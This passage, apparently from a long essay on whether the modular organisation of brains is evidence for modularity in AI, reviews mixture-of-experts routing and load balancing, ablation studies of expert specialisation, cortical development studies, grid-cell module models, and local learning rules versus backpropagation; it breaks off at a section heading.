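An ordinary transformer layer passes every token through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. Each token's vector x goes through three steps.

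1. The router, a small network, computes a score for every expert and converts the scores into probabilities p<sub>i</sub> that sum to 1.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest. *CRAFT* (2026) gives 8 as a common value of k in large models.
3. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its probability.

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the layer's output as

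y = Σ<sub>i∈K</sub> p<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x) + Σ<sub>j</sub> S<sub>j</sub>(x)

where K is the set of chosen experts, E<sub>i</sub> is the output of expert i and S<sub>j</sub> is the output of shared expert j. Since the model uses or skips all the neurons in an expert together, each expert is an obvious candidate for a unit-level module.

Without further guidance, a router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, and the chips that hold the others have little to do. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss to the prediction error:

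L<sub>LB</sub> = n Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub>

Here n is the number of experts, f<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P<sub>i</sub> is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose there are four experts and each token uses one. If the router spreads tokens and probability evenly, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If it sends every token to the same expert with certainty, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

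### Limiting how many machines a token visits

A token's chosen experts are often on other chips, so the chips have to exchange tokens at every mixture-of-experts layer. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) calls this an all-to-all exchange. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, eight per machine. The links inside a machine carried 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 for the links between machines. Without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

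*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives an example with 256 experts in a layer, divided into eight groups of 32, with each group on its own machine. If sending a token to one machine takes time t, a token whose eight experts are all on different machines needs 8t. Experts on the same machine can share one copy of the token, so only the number of machines matters, as is true of such systems in general (*Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, 2026). DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four machines, which cuts the maximum to 4t.

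To apply the limit, V3 adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine, picks the four machines with the largest sums, and then chooses the eight highest-scoring experts on those machines. This can exclude the expert with the highest overall score. For example, a machine whose best two experts score 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.0, so it ranks below a machine whose best two both score 0.6, for a sum of 1.2.

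The limit also gives V3's experts something like a location, in a very crude geometry with eight places. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, two experts can swap places, along with their parts of the router, without changing the output, just as two neurons can. In V3, moving an expert to another machine can change which machines a token visits, and therefore the output.

DeepSeek removed the limit in V4. Its engineers found that communication within a layer takes less time than computation, so it adds no delay if the two happen at once. V4 splits its experts into waves, and the chips compute one wave while the tokens for the next are in transit. In V4-Pro, an expert performs 6,144 arithmetic operations for every byte of communication, so a chip needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for about every 6.1 trillion operations it performs per second to avoid waiting for data. Power then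 became a more important constraint, because chips that compute and communicate at full load can exceed their power limit and have to slow down.

Brains can't avoid the drawbacks of long connections in this way, because an axon takes up space even when its delay does no harm. Some recent AI designs still try to keep tokens local. *BRANCH-MoE* (2026) arranges experts in a tree and puts each large branch on its own part of the hardware. It proves that a strong enough preference for one branch keeps all of a token's experts within that branch.

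### Costs on learning and costs on designers

Clune and colleagues' simulations included a connection cost, and Achterberg and colleagues' networks included a distance penalty. Both acted on the process that shaped each network, so that process could balance each connection's usefulness against the penalty for having it. The theory that neurons specialize to save energy likewise assumes that learning or evolution minimizes energy use.

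In frontier AI, these costs mostly influence the choices engineers make before training: how many experts to have, how many each token can use, and where to put them. Gradient descent then reduces the prediction error within those limits. In V3, sending a token to four machines adds no more to the loss than sending it to one, so training does not directly push the experts on one machine to work without those on other machines. A penalty like Achterberg and colleagues' would keep rewarding the network during training for shortening or weakening connections.

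*TerraceMoE* (2026) trains 16 models under four routing rules to measure how much limits on routing worsen their predictions. Engineers can then decide whether to accept that loss before they write communication software that depends on the limits.

The distinction has exceptions. Experts on the same machine in V3 are more likely to process the same token, which may affect what they learn. *Mixture-of-Experts under Finite-Rate Gating* (2026) develops a theory that treats the router as a communication link with limited capacity and includes that limit in the learning objective. The clearest exception is the load-balancing loss, which turns a hardware cost into something gradient descent can reduce. But it rewards even use of the experts, which can make them less specialized.

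### Why load balancing can prevent specialization by topic

How much load balancing limits specialization depends on which tokens the calculation covers. Suppose a training batch contains a medical article and a computer program. If each text's tokens must be split evenly among the experts, no expert can specialize in medicine, because every expert also has to process an equal share of the program. If only the batch as a whole has to be balanced, some experts can process most of the article while others process most of the program.

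In DeepSeek's experiments, forcing every text to use all the experts seemed to reduce specialization and make predictions very slightly worse. DeepSeek's V3 model mainly balances loads over the whole batch. After each training step, it lowers a number added to the scores of overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a comparison of 16-billion-parameter models, experts specialized more by domain with this method than with a balancing loss. In models with 1 billion parameters, balancing each sequence separately gave a prediction loss of 2.258, compared with 2.253 for two methods that balanced the whole batch.

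Balancing a wider set of tokens across experts requires chips to share their counts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can require extra communication. Wang and colleagues point out that standard implementations save communication by balancing the few documents on each chip separately, which pushes the tokens of a document toward many different experts. Saving communication this way makes it harder for experts to specialize by topic.

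### What experts normally specialize in

Wang and colleagues examined the experts in a standard model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. They grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how the router assigned them to experts. The groups mostly reflected surface features, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Tokens from a single document were spread across many groups.

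Other researchers have found more complex functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts carry out narrow operations, often within one domain. For example, one expert in the model ERNIE responds to the word "and" in "boots and the like" and raises the probability of "like". *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) identifies experts associated with deliberation whose influence carries over between scientific fields. An engineer could not use either kind of expert to remove a model's knowledge of a subject.

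Routing patterns show which experts a token uses but not whether the model needs them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this by ablation in Command A+, Cohere's open 218-billion-parameter model. For each of six domains, they used routing patterns to pick 16 of the model's 128 experts, then blocked the router from choosing them. A group counted as a module only if removing it hurt its own domain more than removing 16 random experts typically would, and hurt each related domain at most a third as much as its own.

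| Experts removed | Rise in loss in own domain | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise in a related domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (math) |
| Math | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable |

After allowing for sampling error, Salomone and colleagues counted only the Arabic group as a module. Removing it raised the model's uncertainty on Arabic text from about that of a choice among 8 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 49. Removing the math group lowered accuracy by 16 points on math problems and also by 11 points on general questions, although the group looks fairly separate in the table. Those two tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

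The one-third rule may be too strict for the languages. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is within the range for removing random experts. Arabic and Spanish therefore come close to a double dissociation, although the Spanish group did not pass the rule. Even this near-dissociation may depend on surface features, since a router can easily detect Arabic's distinctive script and vocabulary. Command A+ may also be less modular than some other models, since the same routing analysis found much more clearly separated groups in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba.

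### Making a document share its experts

Wang and colleagues then changed the training objective to encourage specialization by topic. Their model, EMO, has the same architecture as their standard one, with 128 experts in each layer and 8 active for each token. Both models trained on the same 1 trillion tokens and then went through a short final phase. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts.

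To form the pool, EMO averages the router's probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. The router then selects each token's experts from this pool. Training varies d at random from 8 to the full number of routed experts, so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. EMO doesn't need topic labels, because most documents stay on one topic. It balances the load on experts across many documents at once, so each document can use only some experts while all of them stay in use overall.

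With this rule, the groups of tokens corresponded to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. Wang and colleagues then tested whether a small set of experts could handle one subject. They used sample questions on that subject to find the experts the router favored, deleted the rest, and tested the model on other questions. With 25% of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With 12.5% left, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, a 15-point loss would bring the standard model close to the 25% expected from guessing.

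With all their experts, the two models performed similarly.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the models' overall performance as equal, which is roughly right, but EMO scored lower on four of the five rows. The same happened in shorter training runs on 130 billion tokens, so the shared pools probably reduce performance slightly.

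The rule also helps when developers add it late. Wang and colleagues trained the standard model with shared pools for 50 billion tokens after its first trillion. On MMLU, this version lost 3.5 points with only 25% of its experts and 6.9 with 12.5%, while EMO lost 1.4 and 2.9. Developers might therefore be able to make an existing model more modular without retraining it from scratch.

These results show that a small group of experts is almost sufficient for a subject, but not that the model can handle other subjects without that group, as Ngo's idea of module pruning requires. Testing this would require deleting the experts for medicine, for example, and checking whether the model loses its medical knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for gambling or adult content in apps for children, but they have not tested this. The separation between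 subjects is also incomplete, because every subject relies on the same attention components and shared expert.

### Training experts for brain-like roles

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave each expert a role based on a network in the human brain. They took small open models with about 1 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including its attention component. The copies served as experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and a router sent each token to one of them.

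Training had three stages. First, the experts learned from 3,055 examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of the four roles. Next, the router learned to choose among the experts on the same examples. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 examples with no role labels. The experts largely kept their roles in this last stage, although the training loss contained only prediction error and no term for preserving those roles.

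Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on math, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The language test mainly picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out units in the logic expert. The test for thinking about other minds did not pick out the social expert, perhaps because the test had only 10 pairs of examples. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), a later version of the work, reports similar results from removing experts in a model with 3 billion parameters.

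However, removing the language expert lowered performance on every test, usually to chance. People with brain damage can lose much of their language and still reason well, so language and logic are less separate in this model than in people. This is probably because the model's early layers send most tokens to the language expert whatever the topic.

The specialized models scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuned ones, averaging 36.3 against 35.8 with one base model and 38.7 against 37.7 with the other. Models with the same four experts but random assignments in the first stage averaged 33.6 and 37.6, which is evidence that choosing sensible roles matters. Because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the roles in advance, these scores are not evidence that computing costs produce them. The roles also persisted through a much longer period of training without labels, which is more informative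 than the scores.

### Sparse routing is not enough for modules

EMO and the standard model use the same number of experts for each token, so they save the same amount of computation compared with running every expert. But only in EMO can a small group of experts handle a subject almost alone, because EMO limits how many experts a whole document can use. Sparse routing therefore divides computation among experts, but not necessarily by subject.

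This may also be where AI's compute limits differ most from the brain's energy limit. A standard mixture-of-experts model limits how many experts each token uses, but it can still use most of its experts over a paragraph. If Lennie is right that cortical regions share a fixed energy supply, a brain cannot spread a task over all its regions in the same way. Its energy limit would be more like EMO's shared pool, and could favor specialized regions for a similar reason. None of these studies tested that comparison directly.

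Compute and communication constrain frontier models somewhat as energy and wiring constrain brains, but in standard designs they don't create the same pressure toward modules for broad functions. They therefore do little to restore the argument that modular brains are evidence for modular AI. Developers could still make their models more modular, and EMO suggests that they would lose little performance. They also have a commercial reason to consider it, because a model that can handle a subject with an eighth of its experts needs much less memory.

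## Genetic scaffolds and built-in structure

Genes and early growth start to divide a brain into regions before it learns anything from experience. This early structure is the brain's developmental scaffold. A transformer starts from random weights, with no part assigned to any subject. If brain modules come mainly from the scaffold, brains are little guide to what training does to a network that starts without one.

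### Why a genome can't list every connection

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. A list of the cortex's connections would be far longer. Picking out one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits. If each of those neurons had only 1,000 connections, a low estimate, the list would need 330 trillion bits, or about 55,000 times what the genome can hold. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

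The genome must therefore encode compact rules for growing a brain. For example, a rule might make neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another type. With 1,000 types, a table giving the chance of a connection between every pair of types would have a million entries. At 8 bits per entry, the table would take up about 0.1% of the genome. One entry can apply to millions of neurons, so rules like these tend to produce large groups of neurons with similar connections.

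Those groups don't have to be modules. A rule that connects every neuron to its nearest neighbors is very compact, but it produces something like the ring described earlier, which has no natural boundaries. The bottleneck is a good argument that brains depend on general rules and learning, but we can't infer from it whether those rules divide the brain into modules.

### How the cortex gets its areas

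*Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* describes the two main hypotheses about how the cortex divides into areas. Under the protomap hypothesis, chemical gradients across the embryonic brain give dividing cells information about their position, and the cells pass it on to the neurons they produce. Under the protocortex hypothesis, the cortex begins as a uniform sheet, and outside influences later give each part its identity. The most important of these are fibers from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Animal experiments support both hypotheses.

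The review *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* describes two genes expressed in opposite gradients across the cortex. *Emx2* promotes the areas toward the back and middle, and *Pax6* promotes those toward the front and sides. In mice without *Emx2*, the areas at the back and middle shrink and the others expand. Mice without *Pax6* show the reverse. Genes that mark out areas are active before the thalamic fibers arrive, so the first divisions between areas cannot depend on signals from the senses.

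The fibers then adjust these divisions. If surgeons remove the visual fibers of a macaque's thalamus before birth, the primary visual cortex ends up smaller and its border moves, according to *Combined somatic mutation and transcriptome analysis reveals region-specific differences in clonal architecture*. The commentary *Two gradients, one cortex* describes how Tsyporin and colleagues eliminated the fibers from thalamus to cortex by deleting either of two cortical genes. A gene associated with the sensory system then turned off, while one associated with higher-order regions became active over a wider area. Fibers carrying sensory signals seem to switch on a sensory gene program in the cortex they reach and suppress other programs.

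Neurons also become active before the senses provide useful input. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open. Neighboring cells fire together during these waves, which helps the visual system refine its map of the visual field. Sensory input therefore shapes a cortex that already has areas, pathways and maps.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Researchers can test how much a cortical area's function depends on its input by giving it input from a different sense. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth and removed the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibers from the eyes grew into it instead. It then relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex, so the surgery changed the signals the cortex received but not the pathway from the thalamus to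 the cortex.

In a normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer edges at the same angle sit together, and these groups form an orderly map. When the ferrets were grown, Sharma and colleagues showed them striped patterns at different angles and found a similar map in the rewired auditory cortex. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex. Local wiring had also changed. Tracer injected at one spot revealed about 12 patches of connected neurons, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex.

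The rewired cortex's map was less regular than that of visual cortex and had fewer pinwheel centers, the points around which all the preferred angles are arranged like spokes. It had about 1.1 per square millimeter, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, based on four rewired animals and three normal ones. In separate tests, rewired ferrets used the new pathway to see. When a light appeared where only this pathway could detect it, they responded as they would to a light rather than a sound, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

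These experiments show that a piece of cortex can take on a very different function if its input changes, which favors the view that learning, more than genes, gives an area its function. But the scaffold still determined where the visual signals went. They reached the auditory cortex through an existing pathway, which kept them separate from the signals going to other areas. So although the new input changed the area's function, it did not create the division between that area and others.

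### Raising monkeys without faces

Face-selective regions are among the clearest examples of specialization in the brain, and some researchers have thought they are innate. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques that saw no faces early in life. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they handled the animals, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three had toys, regular play and many other things to look at. Four control monkeys grew up with other monkeys.

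Arcaro and colleagues then scanned all seven monkeys while they looked at pictures. The control monkeys had four or five patches that responded more to faces than to objects, in the usual places along a groove in the temporal lobe. In the monkeys raised without faces, such responses were weak, inconsistent or absent. These monkeys did have normal maps of the visual field, and regions for bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places. Their hand-selective regions were larger than the controls', averaging 311 small blocks of scanned tissue compared with 202.

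Face patches therefore need experience, yet they form in the same places in every normal monkey. Arcaro and colleagues attribute this to the map of the visual field, which newborn macaques already have throughout their visual system. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces usually fall on the center of the map, while scenes also fill the edges. Face patches lie mostly in the part of the cortex that represents the center of vision, and scene regions in the part that represents the periphery. The control monkeys looked at faces more than hands before their face patches had formed, while the deprived monkeys looked more at hands. On this account, the map and a habit of looking at whatever has proved important are enough to produce face patches without a genetic template for faces.

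A critic could reply that the monkeys were born with a face region that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found such regions at birth or a genetic marker for them. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four normally raised monkeys from infancy and found that their face patches emerged gradually. The answer is reasonable, but a study of three deprived monkeys cannot settle the question. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* also reports that later exposure to faces did not bring the deprived monkeys' face regions up to normal strength, perhaps because a critical period had passed.

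The face patches are mixed evidence for modular AI. Their function comes from learning, which supports the idea that varied tasks can produce specialized parts. But if Arcaro and colleagues are right, faces and scenes end up in different places because they arrive at different parts of an existing map. In a transformer, every neuron in an MLP layer receives the same residual stream, so text about medicine and text about law arrive at the same neurons.

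An artificial network deprived of faces gave a different result. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. AlexNet still developed a face-selective module, though a less specific one, and could still recognize and distinguish faces without a significant loss. Features learned from other objects were apparently enough for both. A face-selective part in a monkey and one in an artificial network can therefore have different origins, even if they respond to similar pictures.

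### Where the word area forms

Reading is a stronger test of what learning can do. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have given the brain a region for it. Yet almost everyone who can read has a visual word form area, a patch that responds more to written words than to other images, in nearly the same place.

Researchers scanned 14 children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8. At 8, each child had a patch of the brain that responded more to words than to faces, objects or scrambled words. At 5, the same patch had shown no preference for letters over faces or invented letters. A separate group of eight children who could already read at 5 did show this preference, so the scans were sensitive enough to detect it.

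The researchers then tested whether connections at age 5 could predict where the patch would form. They had usable diffusion MRI scans of the brain's fiber pathways for 11 of the children. They trained a model on all but one child to predict each cortical point's later response to words from its connections, then used it to predict the remaining child's word area. The predicted area was on average 1.3 mm from the real one. A child's own early connections also predicted that child's later responses to words better than other children's responses did. The future word area had stronger connections than a nearby face region did to parts of the temporal and frontal lobes that probably handle language.

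This is the best evidence so far of a specialized region whose function evolution could not have selected for. The scaffold seems to have provided a site well connected to both visual and language areas, and learning to read made that site specialize in reading. The study is small, though, and it shows a correlation. By age 5 the children had also spent years looking at things and listening to speech, so experience may have shaped some of the connections used for the prediction.

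### Discrete modules from smooth gradients

The gradients that mark out cortical areas are smooth, but many areas have sharp borders. Grid cells show how smooth gradients could produce sharp borders. The spacing of their hexagonal firing patterns increases in steps from one end of the entorhinal cortex to the other. Each group of cells shares a similar spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by an average factor of 1.4 to 1.7 from one group to the next.

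*A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) models this with a row of 12 sheets, each 160 by 160 neurons. Each neuron inhibits others in its sheet at a certain distance, which makes the active neurons settle into a triangular pattern. This distance increases gradually from 4 neurons in the first sheet to 15 in the last. Without connections between sheets, the spacing of the patterns also increased gradually, and no modules formed.

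Kang and Balasubramanian then let each neuron excite neurons at about the same position in the neighboring sheet. The 12 sheets now formed three modules. The grid spacing grew by a factor of 1.74 and the pattern rotated by 29.5 degrees from one module to the next.

Two opposing pressures explain the jumps. The excitation favors peaks of activity in the same positions in neighboring sheets, while the growing inhibition distance favors wider spacing. Several sheets in a row therefore keep nearly the same pattern until the mismatch becomes too great. The pattern then jumps to a spacing at which many peaks still line up. In a triangular grid, a third of the points form a larger triangular grid, with √3 ≈ 1.73 times the spacing and a rotation of 30 degrees. The simulations produced almost exactly this change. The result held with added noise, smaller sheets and connections running in the opposite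 direction. Changing the balance between excitation and inhibition produced other ratios.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017), in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, had already obtained discrete modules from interacting units whose spacing would vary smoothly if each worked alone. Ila Fiete, Mikail Khona and Sarthak Chandra published a more general account in *Nature* in 2025. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes their principle, peak selection, in which a smooth gradient and local competition together produce sharply separated modules. The number of modules stays the same when the system grows. Their model also predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the grid spacing does, which experiments could test.

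*How does the modular organization of entorhinal grid cells develop?* (Pilly and Grossberg, 2014) presents a rival model that relies more on learning. In its simulations, cells that respond at different speeds learn different grid spacings as an animal explores. But the inputs to these cells already came in two or three fixed scales, so the model explains how cells settle on one of several discrete scales better than it explains why the scales are discrete. One advantage is that it reproduces the spatial overlap of real grid modules by mixing fast and slow cells at each location, whereas each sheet in Kang and Balasubramanian's model has only one grid spacing.

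If the gradient models are right, grid modules are poor evidence about AI. They form because of a built-in gradient and local connections, and they all do the same kind of job at different scales. They also have no clear structural boundary. In Kang and Balasubramanian's simulations, the connections between sheets are as strong at the border between two modules as they are within a module, so someone searching for densely connected groups would have no reason to place a boundary there.

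### What a transformer has before training

A few hundred lines of code can define a transformer, so its starting description is even more compact than a genome. The code repeats the same layer design many times and fills the weights with random numbers. Repetition alone doesn't rule out modules. The cortex also repeats much the same local circuit, yet Wang, Jiang and Pereira-Obilinovic (2023) propose in *Bifurcation in space* that functional modules can still emerge there. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a sudden change in a system's behavior as conditions change gradually.

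But a transformer layer has no gradient across its neurons. Their initial weights usually come from the same random distribution, so neurons 12 and 13 differ only by chance. If developers retrain the model from new random weights, a function that was in neuron 12 could end up in any other neuron in the layer. The word area, by contrast, forms in nearly the same place in almost every reader, which is a sign of the scaffold.

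Transformers do have some built-in structure. The fixed order of their layers may be the closest thing they have to a developmental gradient, and training cannot undo the division of labor between attention components and MLPs. The design also divides attention into heads and, in mixture-of-experts models, divides the expert layers into experts, but it doesn't give any head or expert a particular job.

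Models that accept images or sound often have something closer to the brain's sensory pathways. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the model that AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned, has separate encoders for images and sound, which pass their output to its language layers. Disabling the image encoder would leave the model able to process sound but not images, and disabling the audio encoder would do the reverse. This double dissociation would not be evidence that training produces modules, because engineers built in the division.

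### Is a built-in division enough?

Heads and experts give a transformer separate parts, but the parts may not take on separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this in a very small recurrent network with two modules. Each neuron connects to every other neuron in its own module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exists.

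In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons and received its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer was one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other module's digit otherwise. The task was very well suited to a division of labor, because each module could recognize its own digit and needed to learn from the other module only whether the other digit was odd or even.

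The modularity score Q follows directly from p. If each module has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of the connections inside. Subtracting that half gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With p = 0.1, for example, Q is 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.5.

| Fraction of connections between modules (p) | Connections in each direction | Q |
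|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman trained a separate network to identify each digit from the activity of a single module. The score is 1 if each module carries information about only its own digit, and 0 if both modules carry the same information. Two other methods, ablating modules and comparing patterns of activity, gave similar results. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

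Some of that sharpness comes from how Q works. Cutting the connections between the modules from about 62 in each direction to 1 removes 98% of them, but raises Q only from 0.41 to 0.498. Q is therefore a poor guide to how independent two modules are. In brain data, the number of modules also affects how to interpret the score. The *C. elegans* nervous system has a Q of 0.49 with six modules, but six equal modules could reach 0.83, so the worm's modules are much further from complete separation than two modules with the same score would be.

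Specialization also depended heavily on whether the inputs were separable. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialization disappeared, because knowing one digit already revealed a lot about the other. Giving each module letters from a different set made specialization stronger. These results are broadly consistent with Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which neurons separate variables that can take their extreme values in every combination.

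The other condition was scarce resources. Modules specialized more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. If each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules was the main factor. If both modules saw both digits, specialization was much weaker and appeared mainly when one module was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

Specialization also changed during a computation. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. A single measurement could therefore be misleading, because a module could look specialized early on and unspecialized a few steps later.

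The brain's sensory pathways resemble the version with separate inputs, because the thalamus sends signals from the eyes and ears to different areas. A transformer layer is more like the version with shared inputs, where specialization was weaker. Whether a language model is short of resources is harder to say, because it may have billions of parameters but fewer neurons than features. Béna and Goodman's networks are far too small to give a threshold for large models. The researchers also looked for specialization only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed it elsewhere. The experiment does show that a built-in division can fail to produce specialization even when the task seems ideal for it.

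### Which modules owe most to the scaffold

The scaffold probably shapes primary sensory areas the most, because gene gradients begin to mark them out before any input arrives and the thalamus then sends each one its own kind of signal. If such areas would form with a probability of 0.95 even when task demands alone could not make a network modular, finding them in brains would not change the starting estimate of 50% in the earlier calculation.

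The word area is at the other end of the range. If the chance of its forming without sufficient task demands were only 0.5, the same calculation would raise the estimate to about 66%. Even this may be too high, because a child learning to read already has the brain's pathways and its limits on wiring and energy. Face patches fall in between, since they need experience but seem to depend on an inherited map to separate faces from scenes. People who argue from brains to AI should therefore give more weight to regions for recently invented skills than to the visual or auditory cortex.

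One objection is that task demands produced the scaffold. Natural selection may have favored genes for separate visual and auditory areas because seeing and hearing are different tasks. If so, even the most innate modules would be evidence that varied tasks favor modularity. The objection is serious because training a model from random weights has to do some of what evolution did for animals, as well as what animals do by learning. But brains also had to save wiring and energy, and the instructions for building them had to fit into a small genome. Innate modules could reflect any of these pressures, so they cannot show that the tasks alone would have been enough.

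## Local learning rules and backpropagation

Experience changes the connections that the scaffold provides, and the learning rule that makes those changes might itself create modules. Brains seem to use local rules, which rely on signals available at each synapse, while transformers learn by backpropagation. If only local rules produce modules, brains are a poor guide to whether transformers will be modular.

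### Two ways to change a connection

The best-known local rule takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. For a connection of strength w<sub>ij</sub> from neuron i to neuron j, its simplest form is

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the two neurons' activities and η sets the size of the change. If both neurons are active, the connection grows. If either is silent, it stays the same. With positive activities this version can only strengthen connections, so other versions add a term that weakens them. Oja's rule, for example, is

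Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η x<sub>j</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>)

Many classical local rules are simple polynomials of this kind, as *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) points out. They need only the activities of the two connected neurons and the current weight of their connection.

For the same connection, the gradient descent step described earlier is

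Δw<sub>ij</sub> = −η ∂L/∂w<sub>ij</sub> = −η x<sub>i</sub> δ<sub>j</sub>

where δ<sub>j</sub> is how fast the loss would rise if neuron j received slightly more input. For a neuron in a middle layer,

δ<sub>j</sub> = φ′(z<sub>j</sub>) Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>jk</sub> δ<sub>k</sub>

Here z<sub>j</sub> is the total input to neuron j, φ′ is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function at z<sub>j</sub>, and k runs over the neurons that j sends signals to.

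Hebb's rule and backpropagation both change a connection's strength by multiplying the sending neuron's activity by a number that belongs to the receiving neuron. In Hebb's rule, that number is the receiving neuron's activity, which is available at the synapse. In backpropagation, it is the receiving neuron's error, which depends on the strength of each of its outgoing connections and the error of each neuron they reach, and so on up to the output. Hebb's rule is therefore much easier to implement in cells, but it can strengthen a connection that makes behavior worse.

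### How close brains may come to gradients

Local learning rules and backpropagation differ in degree. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) arranges theories of learning by how much feedback a synapse receives. Oja's rule uses none. In other theories, all neurons receive the same number, such as a reward, and in some, each neuron receives its own error signal. No current theory explains how a brain could learn from targets or rewards without some top-down feedback.

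Some local rules approximate backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a 2017 model by Whittington and Bogacz in which neurons first settle into a stable pattern of activity and synapses then change by a Hebbian rule. Under certain conditions, these changes converge to the ones backpropagation would make. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a more detailed model of cortical circuits in which the strength of the error signals can be adjusted. With weak signals, the circuit learns much as backpropagation does, but strong signals move neurons toward target activities instead.

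There is now some direct evidence of neuron-specific error signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) let mice rotate a striped pattern on a screen using two small groups of neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The researchers compared signals in each neuron's cell body with signals in its dendrites, the branches that receive input. In all six mice, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the others while the error was shrinking, and the reverse was true while it was growing. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

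When Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the error signals disappeared and learning got worse. But this also made the neurons less active overall, so the loss of the error signals may not be what impaired learning. The signals also followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself, and the researchers have not yet established whether the signals alter synapses. Still, the results make it harder to assume that brains have nothing like a gradient.

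### Modules from neurons that fire together

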